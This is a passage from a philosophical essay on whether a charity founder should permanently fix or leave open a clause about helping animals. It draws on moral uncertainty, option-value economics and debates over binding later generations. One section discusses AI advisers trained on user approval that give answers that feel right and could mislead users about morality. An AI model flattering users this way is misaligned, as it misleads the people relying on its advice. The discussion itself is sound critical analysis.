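If all careful people would eventually reach the same conclusions, it would hardly matter whose reflection the founder trusted. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, William MacAskill says he has been surprised by how many people expect something like this convergence, including some with quite anti-realist views. They think even a world under a single ruler would have a good chance of turning out nearly as well as possible.

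MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue against this in the longer essay for Forethought. They ask whether, if nothing such as an early lock-in prevented it, most people with power would form an accurate view of what is good and be motivated to promote it. They find this unlikely on either account of morality.

If moral realism is true, the correct moral view would probably strike most people as very strange. Some philosophers think that anyone who believes an act is wrong must have some motive to avoid it. In that case, people might refuse to learn a truth that would require them to give up a lot, much as they dislike lectures about giving to charity. Others think a person can sincerely believe an act is wrong and not care. Then everyone might agree on the moral truth without changing how they act.

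If anti-realism is true, the problem arises earlier, because nothing leads different people towards the same view. Subjectivists have little reason to expect everyone's idealised preferences to coincide, because a way of idealising preferences that was correct for everybody would be an objective standard of the kind they doubt. If people each use the way they favour, their reflection will have many *free parameters*, meaning choices that neither facts nor logic can settle. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. People also differ in how they reflect. Some trust intuitions about cases, others prefer simple theories, and some will not move far from their starting views.

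Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with two people who set out from the same spot. After ten metres they must still be close together, whichever way they went, but after 100 miles even a slight difference in direction will have taken them far apart. If their directions differ by one degree, the gap is about 17 centimetres after ten metres and nearly two miles after 100 miles. People have done very little moral reflection so far, and that may be the only reason they agree today.

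The image of the walkers leaves out anything that might pull them together. Suppose each takes steps of equal length in random directions. After 10,000 steps they will typically be about 141 steps apart, and after a million about 1,414. But if each walker also moves 1% of the way towards a shared point before each step, the typical gap settles at about ten steps and stays there. Even a very small pull stops the gap from growing indefinitely, so the argument depends on whether there is one.

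Later conclusions could deserve deference if they rest on newly discovered facts. Philosophical Multicore's *Notes on the possibility of moral progress* (2026) predicts that facts will eventually resolve almost all moral disagreements, including many that look like differences in basic values. One example is the disagreement over whether two identical copies of a mind have twice as much experience as one. People might also correct simple inconsistencies. Many donors would rather help one identifiable child than a larger anonymous group, but they would presumably drop this preference if they learned that the group included the same child.

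The essay also lists a few moral claims that its author cannot imagine any investigation supporting or refuting. One is that equally intense experiences matter equally, whoever has them, so a human's suffering should not count for more just because of species. The founder's clause depends largely on this claim. So even an author who is optimistic about what facts can settle thinks they may not settle the founder's question.

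The philosopher Michael Smith argues that because moral debate has tended to produce agreement, present disagreements will probably yield to informed and rational discussion. He thinks the best explanation of this convergence is that there are moral facts people can come to know. Hassan (2019), in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, objects that people can come to agree through causes that are not reasons, such as conquest or trade, and that such agreement is no evidence of a moral fact. Reflection could also lead people to agree on a mistake, if everybody who reflected for long enough came to accept the same very catchy idea.

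A better reply for the founder's purposes is that she needs much less agreement than Moorhouse and MacAskill do. They want to know whether people would agree closely enough to create a future nearly as good as possible, and small differences matter enormously at that scale. She needs agreement on only one clause. Two utilitarians who could never agree on the best possible experience might still agree that a charity should be allowed to help a pig. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people with different ultimate values can agree on the first several items on a list of improvements before they diverge.

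Some philosophers go further and deny that moral progress has to lead to agreement. Sodoma, in *Functionalist Conceptions of Moral Progress and the Plurality of Ways of Life*, defends accounts on which people created morality and it serves a function. Philip Kitcher thinks the function is to make up for failures of altruism, and David Velleman thinks it is to let people make sense of one another. On these accounts, a change is progress if it helps a moral code serve its function better, so two communities can both improve while remaining different. Sodoma adds that Europeans who assumed everyone must converge often took their own way of life as the endpoint and used the idea to justify colonialism.

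This is a useful warning against treating disagreement as failure, but it does little for the animals in the founder's case. If the purpose of morality is to help people live together, a moral code might serve that purpose very well and still leave out beings who take no part in human society.

### Choosing a better self to trust

An anti-realist who wants to defer to an idealised self must say which one. Carlsmith, whose best guess about morality is roughly idealizing subjectivism, shows how hard this is. Most versions of the view require the idealised self to have full information. No human brain could hold that much, so he imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy.

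This "galaxy Joe" shows Carlsmith an ideal world, in which light bounces in intricate patterns between microscopic mirrors. Galaxy Joe says this is a bit like happiness but, in short, not conscious. He also says that filling the world with happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or gone mad. Carlsmith would agree with galaxy Joe if he became him, but brainwashed people also come to agree with their captors.

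The same problem arises with ordinary persuasion. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or bad logic but regularly turns readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would do the same to her. She would say beforehand that it corrupts people, but after reading it she would say it had opened her eyes. One suggestion is to distrust any method that could have convinced you of anything, as hypnosis might. This test catches some cases, but it also flags people's attachment to their hometowns, which they would have formed wherever they grew up and which few would call brainwashing. Some ideas may also take people over because of their content, and the test would miss those.

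Carlsmith considers three ways of identifying the right kind of reflection. The first is to require full information. But the order in which a person learns things may affect where she ends up, and she can't work out how to weigh two conflicting values from facts alone. The second is to use whatever method of reflection she favours now. But most people are conflicted about that too, and she would be unable to discover that the method she favoured was a bad one. The third is to use the method her idealised self would choose, but this is circular. Almost any process can pass this test, because it can produce people who approve of it. So a future board's satisfaction with its own reasoning gives the founder almost no evidence that the reasoning is good.

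He still suggests that she treat better-informed versions of herself as advisers. They may disagree about a great deal but agree on some points. Hardly any of them, for example, will want to spend their lives eating bricks. The adviser he trusts most is a ghostly version of himself, no cleverer than he is, who can travel anywhere in space and time and see how other people live. If the ghost built a civilisation of other ghosts and enhanced minds, he would trust its advice less as it became harder to recognise. He thinks that at some point a person has to choose whom to follow, and that no further fact about idealised selves will settle the choice.

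A reader of the essay suggested reducing the problem by taking small steps and having each improved self approve the next. A foundation does something like this when its trustees choose their successors. Small steps are safer than a leap to galaxy Joe, but errors can build up. If something important has a 1% chance of being lost at each of a hundred handovers, and nobody ever recovers it, its chance of surviving them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

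### Taking a moral view on someone's word

Even if the founder could identify better judges, some philosophers would think it odd for her to adopt a moral view just because those judges held it. Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat and begins to wonder whether it is wrong. Without thinking it through, Eleanor asks a reliable friend, who tells her that it is, and she believes it. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but thinks Eleanor still lacks moral understanding, which includes being able to explain why it is wrong and to work out the answer in similar cases. If someone asked Eleanor about leather shoes, she would have to go back to her friend. Hills thinks people need this understanding to do the right thing for the right reasons, so they should usually think for themselves.

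Sarah McGrath asks why such deference seems strange when the person deferring already has all the relevant non-moral facts. People readily rely on weather forecasters. If there are moral facts, and some people know them better than others, relying on those people should seem just as ordinary. She thinks realists in particular need to explain why it doesn't. Part of the explanation may be that moral experts are hard to identify, since nobody can check their verdicts the way people check a forecast.

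David Enoch defends moral deference by appealing to risk. He says he tends to support his country's wars when they start and regret it later, while a friend usually judges them better from the beginning. Enoch thinks he should defer to his friend about the next war. If he insisted on his own judgement, he would knowingly increase the chance of supporting an unjust war, which would harm other people. He accepts that someone who defers is missing something valuable, but thinks this loss matters less than the danger to others.

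If the founder has a 60% chance of being right and a board of the first kind in the table has an 80% chance, ignoring the board doubles the risk of a mistake from 20% to 40%. The harm from a mistake would fall on animals, so it seems self-indulgent for her to run that risk for the sake of her own understanding.

Enoch's argument works only if the founder can tell who is more reliable, which is where McGrath's difficulty matters most. Enoch's own example suggests a partial answer. He trusts his friend because he has repeatedly come to share his friend's opinion after learning more. The founder could similarly look at past disputes in which she eventually changed her mind and ask who she now thinks was right at the start. This check is better than none, but it is weak because her present view may be wrong too.

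Leaving the clause open avoids part of the dispute. The founder doesn't have to take anyone's word that animals deserve her money, and the trustees can act on reasons they understand, so Hills would have much less to object to. But the founder still has to judge how reliable people she will never meet are likely to be. Entrenching the clause would not avoid this, because she would then be trusting her own judgement over that of everyone who came later.

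### Testing the process

The founder cannot check the trustees' conclusions in advance, so she can only ask how they will reach them. Five tests follow from the difficulties discussed so far.

- **Better evidence.** The later people know something relevant that she doesn't, such as what fish can feel.
- **Exposure to criticism.** Opponents could speak freely, and the later people answered their best arguments.
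- **Freedom from interested pressure.** Nobody stood to gain money, safety or status by reaching this conclusion, or the reasoners would have reached it anyway.
- **Ability to explain.** They could give her reasons that she would recognise as reasons, starting from things she already believes.
- **Correction of errors.** The same process has found and reversed its own mistakes before, and it could reverse this conclusion too.

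A process can fail the fourth test and still reach the right conclusion. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine trying to explain the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. He would lack so many of the necessary ideas that a sound argument might not persuade him. But when an explanation fails, the founder loses her best way to tell insight from brainwashing, so she should rely more on the other tests.

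They also mention the Mormon Church's rejection of polygamy, which illustrates how the tests apply. For much of the nineteenth century, polygamy was a defining practice of the Church and had full religious approval. The United States government put intense pressure on the Church to end it. In 1890 the Church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation that the Church should prohibit polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

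The Church's critics had the power to punish it, so the change fails the test of interested pressure. A revelation also gives outsiders no reasons to weigh. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't suggest that the leaders had learned anything new about how polygamy affected wives or children. The change also doesn't show that the Church could find its own errors, since the same threats could have made it give up a good practice. Someone who thinks polygamy is wrong can welcome the result, but Woodruff's change of mind should not make her more confident in her view. A Mormon today who has studied such marriages and opposes them may have much better evidence than Woodruff did.

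Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that advanced AI could let each person run billions of simulations of their own reflection, from different starting points and over millions of simulated years. It could also produce arguments that no human had thought of. An artificial adviser like this would easily pass the test of better evidence, and it could point out simple errors of reasoning that people had missed.

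It might do worse on criticism and pressure. Politicians tend to appoint advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, and people could use AI the same way. Trustees who liked the founder's restriction could tell an AI adviser to take it as given. If a developer trained advisers on users' approval, it would select for answers that feel right, and the trustees could end up like the board that chose the most convincing of a hundred proposals. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, has raised the possibility that AI systems will give different people very different answers to philosophical questions. Two factions on a board could then each become more confident in its original view.

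Dai's larger worry is that developers might succeed in building AI that serves its users' wishes but is still bad at philosophy. Such an AI could lead people to false moral conclusions without any hostile aim, and users who were no better at philosophy would not notice. He has also suggested that AI might speed up philosophy more than science, because philosophers don't have to wait for experiments. But scientists also rely on experiments to discover that they are wrong, so an adviser that could do a thousand years of moral philosophy in a week might accumulate mistakes without correcting them.

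One reply is that humans have the same weakness. If an AI system handles today's moral questions at least as well as the best human philosophers, there is no obvious reason to expect it to do worse than they would on new ones. And the people who make important decisions are rarely the best philosophers. This comparison is fair and could justify taking an AI adviser's opinion seriously, but it is hard to establish that the system is as good as the best philosophers. People can rate its arguments on familiar questions, as Cooper and colleagues did with models' judgements of critiques, but the ratings will be least reliable where the system has surpassed the people rating it.

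The founder's trustees could reduce the danger by using AI mainly for things they can check. They can verify a claim about the nervous systems of fish, and they can judge for themselves whether a new objection to the clause is sound. If they get used to accepting verdicts without reasons, they will be in Eleanor's position, and over time fewer of them will be able to tell when a verdict is wrong.

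## Working out whether a choice is worth leaving open

The founder now has a rough estimate of the chance that further reasoning will overturn her verdict, and some ways of judging whether later people reason well. To decide about the clause, she also needs to know how much a correction would be worth and what she would give up to keep one possible. Economists developed a method for choices like this in the 1970s while studying whether to build on undeveloped land.

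### Where option value comes from

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher studied decisions that nobody can undo, as did the economist Claude Henry the same year. Fisher later set out a simple version of the model in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997). A planner chooses now whether to preserve or develop a piece of land. Development is permanent, but if he preserves the land, he can choose again after learning how much development is worth compared with preservation.

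Suppose development will turn out to be worth either 10 more than preservation or 8 less, with equal chances. On average it is worth 1 more, so a planner who looks only at the average will think he may as well build now. If he waits, he can build in the good case and leave the land alone in the bad one, which is worth 5 on average. The difference is the option value:

option value = average of the best choices − best of the average choices = 5 − 1 = 4

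The planner should therefore wait unless building early would bring more than 4 in extra benefits before the later choice. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, missed this because they used the averages. The result doesn't depend on the planner being cautious, since he treats a gain of 10 as ten times as good as a gain of 1.

The OECD says that option value of this kind requires uncertainty, an irreversible commitment and an opportunity to learn more. The founder's clause meets the first two conditions, and the dispute about a ceiling concerns the third. If moral philosophy can go no further, her trustees will learn nothing from it by waiting, though they might still learn new facts about fish.

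Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, tested Henry's conclusion that people who expect more information before their later choices should commit themselves less today. Their subjects largely behaved this way. But according to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the conclusion can fail in theory for people who strongly prefer a steady flow of benefits over time.

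Fisher's planner doesn't know what the land will be worth, but he is sure how to value it. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) also allows for uncertainty about what people will want in future, which can be a strong reason for conservation. The founder has a more basic uncertainty about what people *ought* to value.

### What moral information is worth

In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord extend the economists' method to this kind of uncertainty. They define *moral information* as anything that should change your confidence in a fundamental moral claim, such as an argument, an intuition or an experience. The value of that information is the expected value of deciding with it minus the expected value of deciding without it.

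Their main example is close to the founder's situation. The head of a foundation has $10 million to give away. She can fund malaria prevention, which adds a year of healthy human life for every $100, or 100,000 years in all. Or she can fund campaigns against battery cages, which would move 380 million hens into cage-free housing for a year each. She is 99% sure that moving a hen for a year has no moral value, and thinks there is a 1% chance that it is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. The expected value of the hen campaigns is therefore 38,000 healthy human years, so she should fund malaria prevention.

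If she learned that the hens did matter, the campaigns would be worth 3.8 million human years, 3.7 million more than the malaria grant. Even if the chance of this is only 1%, learning the truth is worth 37,000 years. She should be willing to pay up to $3.7 million on top of the $10 million to find out.

Nobody can sell her certainty, so the authors next suppose that she reads the philosophical literature and sees which side it favours:

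| Chance that the literature is right | Chance that it favours the hens | Her confidence in the hens if it does | Most she should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 100% | $3.7 million |
| 90% | 10.8% | 8.3% | $2.3 million |
| 75% | 25.5% | 2.9% | $0.3 million |
| 70% | 30.4% | 2.3% | Nothing |

If the literature's reliability is below about 73%, it is worthless to her, because she would fund malaria prevention whatever its conclusion. At 90%, she should follow it even though she would still think the hens probably don't matter, because the campaigns would do so much good if the hens did matter.

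The example uses realistic costs but invented levels of confidence, so it shows only that moral information *can* be worth a lot. The authors point out that foundations spend almost nothing on getting such information. Most pick a cause, such as education, and then work hard to find the best projects within it.

The authors suggest estimating how likely you are to change your mind by looking at how often ethical study has changed it before. Christian Tarsney objected that people who often change their views may have been overconfident. The authors agree that people sometimes react too strongly to new arguments, but add that self-interest and conformity also stop people from changing their minds when they should.

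### When free information can hurt

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an ideal reasoner never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before deciding. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, describes two forerunners, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. The lecture notes *Sequential Decisions* restate the theorem as advice that it is strictly better to wait for free evidence if it might change your final decision.

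The proof, as given by Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, depends on one inequality. Let g(k, j) be the value of act j if the evidence turns out to be k, multiplied by the chance of k. Then:

Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j)

On the left, the reasoner sees the evidence and picks the best act for each result, while on the right she has to pick one act for all of them. She can't do worse on the left, because she could always ignore the evidence and choose the same act every time.

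Skyrms shows that the theorem also holds if the decision-maker runs no experiment and just thinks, hoping for an insight, provided she now believes she should trust her later opinion. This condition is a form of van Fraassen's Reflection principle.

Good's theorem assumes that gathering the evidence doesn't spoil the options. Skyrms gives the example of an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and makes sure it is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes someone who no longer enjoys a novel after learning from a plot summary who the villain is. Moral inquiry can do similar damage. If a country debated every ten years whether some minority should keep the right to vote, the debates would harm that minority even if it won every time.

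The reasoner also needs precise probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that the theorem does not hold for people with imprecise beliefs or desires. The founder's beliefs are imprecise if she can say only that her confidence is between 50% and 70%.

The assumption that matters most for her is that whoever decides later will respond to the evidence correctly and then choose the best act. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever the evidence shows. He also imagines a compulsive loser, who draws the right conclusions and then deliberately picks the worst option. Neither should expect to benefit from free evidence.

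The guarantee can fail even when the founder's trustees are less strange than this. A trustee whose sister runs an animal sanctuary might vote to drop the restriction whatever the arguments are. A perfectly rational trustee whose values differ from the founder's would choose what was best by his own values. Good's theorem implies that more information would be good for his purposes, but not that it would be good for hers. If she leaves the clause open, she lets other people gather information but also gives them power over the decision.

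### The rule

To take account of both, the founder can compare the open clause with the permanent one. They lead to different results only if the trustees change the verdict. Four numbers matter:

- P is the chance that they change it.
- S is the value at stake, meaning how much better the right rule is than the wrong one.
- r is the chance that a changed verdict is right.
- C is the cost of waiting.

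If the trustees change the verdict and are right, the open clause gains S. If they change it and are wrong, it loses S. So its expected benefit, before costs, is:

P × [r × S − (1 − r) × S] = P × S × (2r − 1)

She should leave the choice open if:

P × S × (2r − 1) > C

Any r below one half makes the left side negative. Suppose S is 40 and the trustees learn nothing, but there is a 30% chance that a faction drops the restriction anyway. If the founder thinks there is a 40% chance that dropping it is right, the open clause is worth 0.3 × 40 × (0.8 − 1), or −2.4. An ideal reasoner whose stakes were equal on both sides would change her verdict only when she thought the new one at least as likely to be right as the old one, so her r would never be below one half.

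The founder measures value in years of the foundation's ordinary work. She estimates that having the right rule instead of the wrong one is worth 40 years of that work, so S is 40. She sets C at 2 to cover legal work, the trustees' time, quarrels on the board, and donors who give less because they want a guarantee. She leaves the harm from mistaken changes out of C because r already accounts for it.

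P is 0.336, her earlier estimate of the chance that further reasoning would overturn her verdict. If it did, she would be only 40% confident in the restriction, so the chance that the new verdict was right would be 0.6. Using these figures for the trustees assumes that they would follow the reasoning as well as she would and then act on it. The open clause is worth:

0.336 × 40 × (1.2 − 1) = 2.69

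This is more than 2, so she should leave the clause open, though she gains only about 0.69, or eight months of the foundation's work.

The benefit seems small for a decision with 40 years of work at stake. Learning the truth today would be worth 0.4 × 40, or 16, because there is a 40% chance that she is about to make a mistake. If the trustees learned the truth only when philosophy can improve and serious reasoning continues, which has a probability of 0.56, the open clause would be worth 8.96. The trustees' own errors reduce that to 2.69. On her figures, if reasoning continues, they would drop a wrong restriction 90% of the time, but they would also drop a right one 40% of the time. If they dropped right restrictions less often, her open clause would be worth much more.

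### How secure the answer is

Each of the founder's estimates can be wrong by some amount before her decision changes. If she keeps the others fixed, the break-even points are:

| Estimate | Her figure | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that philosophy is not at its ceiling | 0.8 | about 0.6 |
| Chance of a changed verdict (P) | 0.336 | 0.25 |
| Chance that a changed verdict is right (r) | 0.6 | about 0.57 |
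| Value at stake (S) | 40 | about 30 |
| Cost of waiting (C) | 2 | about 2.69 |

Her decision is most sensitive to r. Her estimate of the chance that philosophy has room to improve could fall from 80% to 65% and she should still leave the clause open, but if she lowered r from 0.6 to 0.57, she should entrench it. So she would do better to spend an extra month studying how the trustees will reason than studying whether philosophy has a limit.

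Small errors in several estimates also add up. If she put the chance of room to improve at 0.7 and r at 0.58, neither would be past its break-even point, but the open clause would be worth only 1.88, less than its cost of 2. Nobody knows numbers like these to within a few points, so her choice is close.

### When belief in a ceiling matters

If the founder keeps her other estimates, the open clause is worth 3.36 times the chance that philosophy has not reached its ceiling. She can use this formula to see when her view about the ceiling should affect her decision.

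If the downside of leaving the clause open is 2, the founder needs at least a 60% chance that philosophy can improve, so her decision depends on whether she thinks it has reached its limit. If the downside is 0.2, because a lawyer can add one sentence and no donor minds, she needs only a 6% chance. She should then leave the clause open even if she is 90% sure that philosophy has reached its limit. If the downside is 4, she should entrench the clause even if she is certain that philosophy can improve. Her view about the limit therefore matters only when the downside is neither very small nor very large.

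The reason for believing in a ceiling also matters. If nothing is left to find, or people are not clever enough to find it, then P is low. If the methods are the only problem, P may be high while r is close to one half, in which case the open clause is worth very little however often the trustees change their minds.

If the trustees can easily reverse the choice later, the founder loses little by choosing now, so belief in a ceiling is also irrelevant. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that reversibility comes in degrees. It depends on how much the effects of a choice would fade on their own and how much people could undo them.

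Even a clause written to be permanent may be partly reversible. Suppose there is some chance that a court would let the trustees amend it as freely as if it were open. The founder gains from openness only if the court would refuse, so the gain of 2.69 falls by that percentage. If the chance exceeds about one in four, openness is no longer worth a cost of 2.

### When the stakes are unequal

The rule uses a single number for the value at stake, so it treats the two possible mistakes as equally bad. If they are not, let G be what the trustees gain by rightly dropping the restriction, and L what they lose by wrongly dropping it. The rule becomes:

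P × [r × G − (1 − r) × L] > C

The hens are an extreme case. When the literature is 90% reliable and favours the hens, r is only 8.3%, but G is 3.7 million years of healthy life and L is 100,000, so the information is well worth having even though a changed verdict would probably be wrong.

Very unequal stakes are often a reason to change course now, so the founder can't strengthen the case for waiting just by putting in a very large G. If wrongly excluding animals is more than one and a half times as bad as wrongly including them, 0.4 × G is greater than 0.6 × L, and she should drop the restriction today even though she is 60% confident that it is right.

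G and L are also hard to determine, because the founder has to compare values across moral theories. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord show how much can depend on this comparison. Suppose that ordinary morality gives a unit of human welfare a value of 10,000 and a unit of animal welfare a value of 1. Someone who decides that they matter equally could raise animals to 10,000 or lower humans to 1. Neglecting animals would be a terrible mistake after the first change but a minor one after the second. They treat these as two different theories and think people can have some confidence in each.

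If the founder gives the first theory even a small probability, its huge numbers may dominate her calculation. The authors find it somewhat plausible that the theory with the higher stakes should have the most influence, but they worry that following a very improbable theory for this reason would be fanatical. When theories can't be compared at all, they propose rescaling them so that each theory's values for the options have the same variance, or spread. The founder can then calculate, but the result depends on how she chose to rescale the theories, so she should trust it less than an estimate of costs.

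With her other estimates, and if the stakes are about equal on both sides, she needs to know only whether S is above or below 30. If it is above 30 on every comparison she finds reasonable, the difficulty doesn't affect her decision, but if some of those comparisons put it far below 30, she can't use the calculation to decide.

### The cost of delay

Waiting can cause losses that acting later can't undo, though people sometimes treat it as the safe choice. Sunstein (2008) notes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. If the trustees take fifty years to decide that hens matter, they can't help the hens that lived in those years. The value at stake should therefore include only what a correction could still achieve when it came. If half the 40 years' worth of benefit would be gone by then, S would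 be 20, and the open clause would be worth only 1.34.

The founder can limit the loss from leaving the question open because she can keep making grants in the meantime. The foundation can help people now and help animals later if its trustees change their minds. Someone who has to stop acting in order to learn loses much more.

*Moral Uncertainty* gives the example of Sophie, who could become a lawyer and improve the lives of 22 relatives, or work for a charity and save the lives of 100 strangers. She is 95% confident that helping her family matters a hundred times more, and thinks there is a 5% chance that strangers matter just as much. By the authors' calculation, she should be willing to spend more than sixteen years of a forty-year career studying ethics if this would tell her the answer. They stress that this is an upper limit. She may learn most of what she needs in a few years, and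 if people do more good later in their careers, shortening hers to study would sacrifice more good than the calculation assumes.

Delay can also destroy an opportunity. Another donor might offer to double the founder's gift only if she signs the charter this year. If she spends the year thinking about one clause, she loses that money, which may matter more than getting the clause right. She might do better to sign the charter now and leave the clause open.

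### When not deciding settles the matter

Fisher's planner has one permanent option and one that keeps both possibilities open. Many moral choices are harder to keep open. Suppose the trustees can't agree whether a rare species matters in itself, and it will die out within ten years unless someone pays to protect it. If they postpone the grant until they agree, they will have decided against the species. To keep the choice open, they have to spend money now on a species that may not matter in itself, and that money is part of the cost of waiting.

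MacAskill applies a similar idea to a whole society. In Forethought's series he describes *viatopia*, a state in which society could guide itself towards a nearly best outcome, whatever that turned out to be. It would probably require a very low risk of extinction, many moral views flourishing side by side, and careful ways of making major decisions. People would have to work to create and maintain it, and merely putting decisions off would not be enough.

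Sometimes people can learn what they need to know only by committing themselves. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* considers genetically modified organisms, where an irreversible release may be the only way to get new information. The usual case for waiting can then disappear, because people who wait learn nothing new. A founder choosing between two permanent ways of organising a community might be in the same position if nobody could judge either without living in it for a generation. Delay would leave P at zero, so she would have to choose on her present judgement.

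## Ways of leaving value choices to later people

A founder who leaves her clause open must still specify who may change it, by what vote, and when. The older literature on such arrangements starts with the question of whether one generation has any right to bind the next.

### Whether the living may bind their successors

In *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), Immanuel Kant imagines the clergymen of a church synod swearing to an unalterable creed so that they can watch over their congregations for ever. He considers such an agreement void, even if the highest power in the land confirms it. He argues that one age may not prevent the next from extending its knowledge and correcting its errors. He calls doing so a crime against human nature because he thinks human beings are meant to progress.

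His test for any law is whether a people could have imposed it on itself. A people could adopt a fixed creed for a short, stated period while it waited for something better, provided everyone remained free to criticise the creed in print. Once the critics' case had become public and reliable enough, they could ask the ruler, even without unanimous support, to protect congregations that wanted a new creed. They could not force anyone to give up the old creed.

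Kant demands less than he may seem to. He thinks a clergyman must teach his church's creed in the pulpit and an officer must obey orders, although both may publish their objections. A trustee who followed the founder's restriction at work and criticized it in print would be doing what Kant recommends. So the founder's permanent clause doesn't prevent enlightenment in his sense, but it does prevent the later stage, when well-supported criticism changes the institution. The clause also binds far fewer people than a state church does, since other charities could help animals whatever her charter required.

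Five years later, Thomas Jefferson went further in *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789), claiming that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it and take its produce but may not burden it for those who follow. To find out how long a generation's authority lasts, he used a table of deaths by the naturalist Buffon. He calculated that in a society of constant size, half of the people over 21 would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. Since most of the adults who made a law would then be dead, he concluded that every law and constitution expires after 19 years, and that if it is enforced for longer, it is imposed by force, not by right. People live longer now, so the same method would probably give more than thirty years in a rich country.

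Jefferson applied the principle to land given in perpetuity to churches, hospitals and colleges. He thought a legislature could authorise such gifts only for its own time, so he would have let a founder's restriction last for a generation at most.

He also considered the objection that people who can repeal a law are as free as if it had expired. He replied that repeal is much harder because the people can't all assemble, their representatives are chosen unequally, factions capture councils, and bribery and private interests also get in the way. A law that expires on its own avoids these obstacles.

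In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (1790), Madison replied that the same obstacles that make it hard to repeal a bad law also make it hard to renew a good one in time. If people missed the deadline for renewing a constitution, they would have no government, and if they missed it for ordinary laws, most property rights would vanish. Property would lose value as each deadline approached, and the revisions would create factions that might not otherwise exist. He added that the dead sometimes leave benefits along with burdens. For example, a generation that borrows to repel an invasion does its descendants a service and can fairly ask them to help pay.

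Madison's most general objection concerns majority rule. He argued that a majority has no natural right to bind a minority. It gets that right from an earlier agreement, which could have required more than a majority. People born later never expressly accepted the agreement, so if silence doesn't count as consent, majority rule doesn't bind them either. Jefferson's living majority therefore depends on a rule made by earlier generations.

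For governments, Madison seems to have the stronger practical argument. The founder's case is different, because nobody's house or contract depends on her restriction. If it lapsed by accident, the trustees would only have more freedom than she intended. That could still be harmful, as the comparison of her draft clauses will show.

### Entrenchment in law

Legal systems differ in how easily later people can change them. The British Parliament can change almost any law, including constitutional law, by a simple majority. Amending the United States Constitution normally takes two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. Thirteen of the fifty states can block an amendment, so in theory the thirteen smallest, with less than 5% of the population, could stop a change that everyone else wanted.

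Some constitutional provisions cannot be amended. Article 79(3) of Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, forbids amendments that abolish the division of the country into states or affect certain principles, including human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. The drafters had seen a two-thirds requirement fail to protect the previous constitution. In March 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler's government the power to make laws without parliament, including laws that departed from the constitution. The vote passed with the required two thirds, after the government had arrested or driven out the Communist members and while stormtroopers stood in the building.

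This history supplies the best argument for entrenchment. People who capture an institution usually capture its procedure for changing the rules. If that procedure can't change some rules, they have to break the law openly to get around them, which may rally opponents and gives courts a reason to resist. Entrenchment can also guard against drift. Suppose a foundation serves an unpopular group of patients, and its donors and trustees lose interest in them for a decade. A permanent clause keeps the money reserved for those patients until opinion recovers.

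But people can entrench a mistake just as easily. The United States Constitution originally barred any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. In 1861 Congress approved an amendment that would have permanently barred the federal government from interfering with slavery in the states. Then the Civil War began, and too few states ratified the amendment. If the states had ratified it and later generations had obeyed it, Congress could never have proposed the amendment that abolished slavery in 1865.

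What a clause protects from change therefore matters as much as how firmly it protects it. The German clause mostly preserves the conditions under which people can notice and correct errors, although it also protects human dignity, which is a substantive moral value. Germans have still been able to extend moral concern. In 2002 they amended the Basic Law to make the protection of animals an aim of the state, without making human dignity less secure. The founder's draft instead fixes a verdict about who matters and has no provisions for keeping the trustees honest, well informed or open to criticism.

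She might hope that a court would correct the clause if it turned out badly. In many common-law countries, courts can change a charity's purposes under a doctrine called *cy-près*, from the Norman French for "as near as possible". They traditionally do so when a purpose has become impossible or impracticable. English law now also allows changes when the original purpose is no longer a suitable and effective way to use the money, given the spirit of the gift and changed social conditions. In 1867, for example, after slavery was abolished, a Massachusetts court redirected a bequest for anti-slavery campaigning to the education of freed slaves.

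Courts can do this fairly readily when the world has changed and the donor's aim is still clear. They are more reluctant when someone merely thinks the money could do more good elsewhere. In 1986 a California court refused to let trustees spend Beryl Buck's fortune outside Marin County, one of the richest counties in the United States, because the county still had needs the money could meet. People will presumably always have needs the founder's money could meet, so a court would have little reason to find that her restriction had failed.

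Stephen Girard's will is a closer parallel. Girard, a Philadelphia banker who died in 1831, left a fortune for a school for poor, white, orphaned boys. The school admitted its first black pupils in 1968, after years of protest and litigation. That change required a constitutional ban on racial discrimination, and the law has no comparable rule about animals. Judging by these cases, the chance that a court would free the founder's trustees is well below one in four, the minimum for openness to be worthwhile.

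### Specifying a process instead of an answer

A court that asks what the spirit of a gift requires is asking roughly what the donor would have wanted in circumstances she did not foresee. Some writers on artificial intelligence want a machine to answer a far more ambitious version of this question. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom presents *indirect normativity* as an alternative to choosing a superintelligence's final values directly. Because people may not know what they want, what is good for them or what is right, he suggests that they specify a process for finding values and leave the machine to carry it out. Pablo's *Indirect normativity* gives the example of telling the machine to pursue whatever a rational agent would value under ideal conditions.

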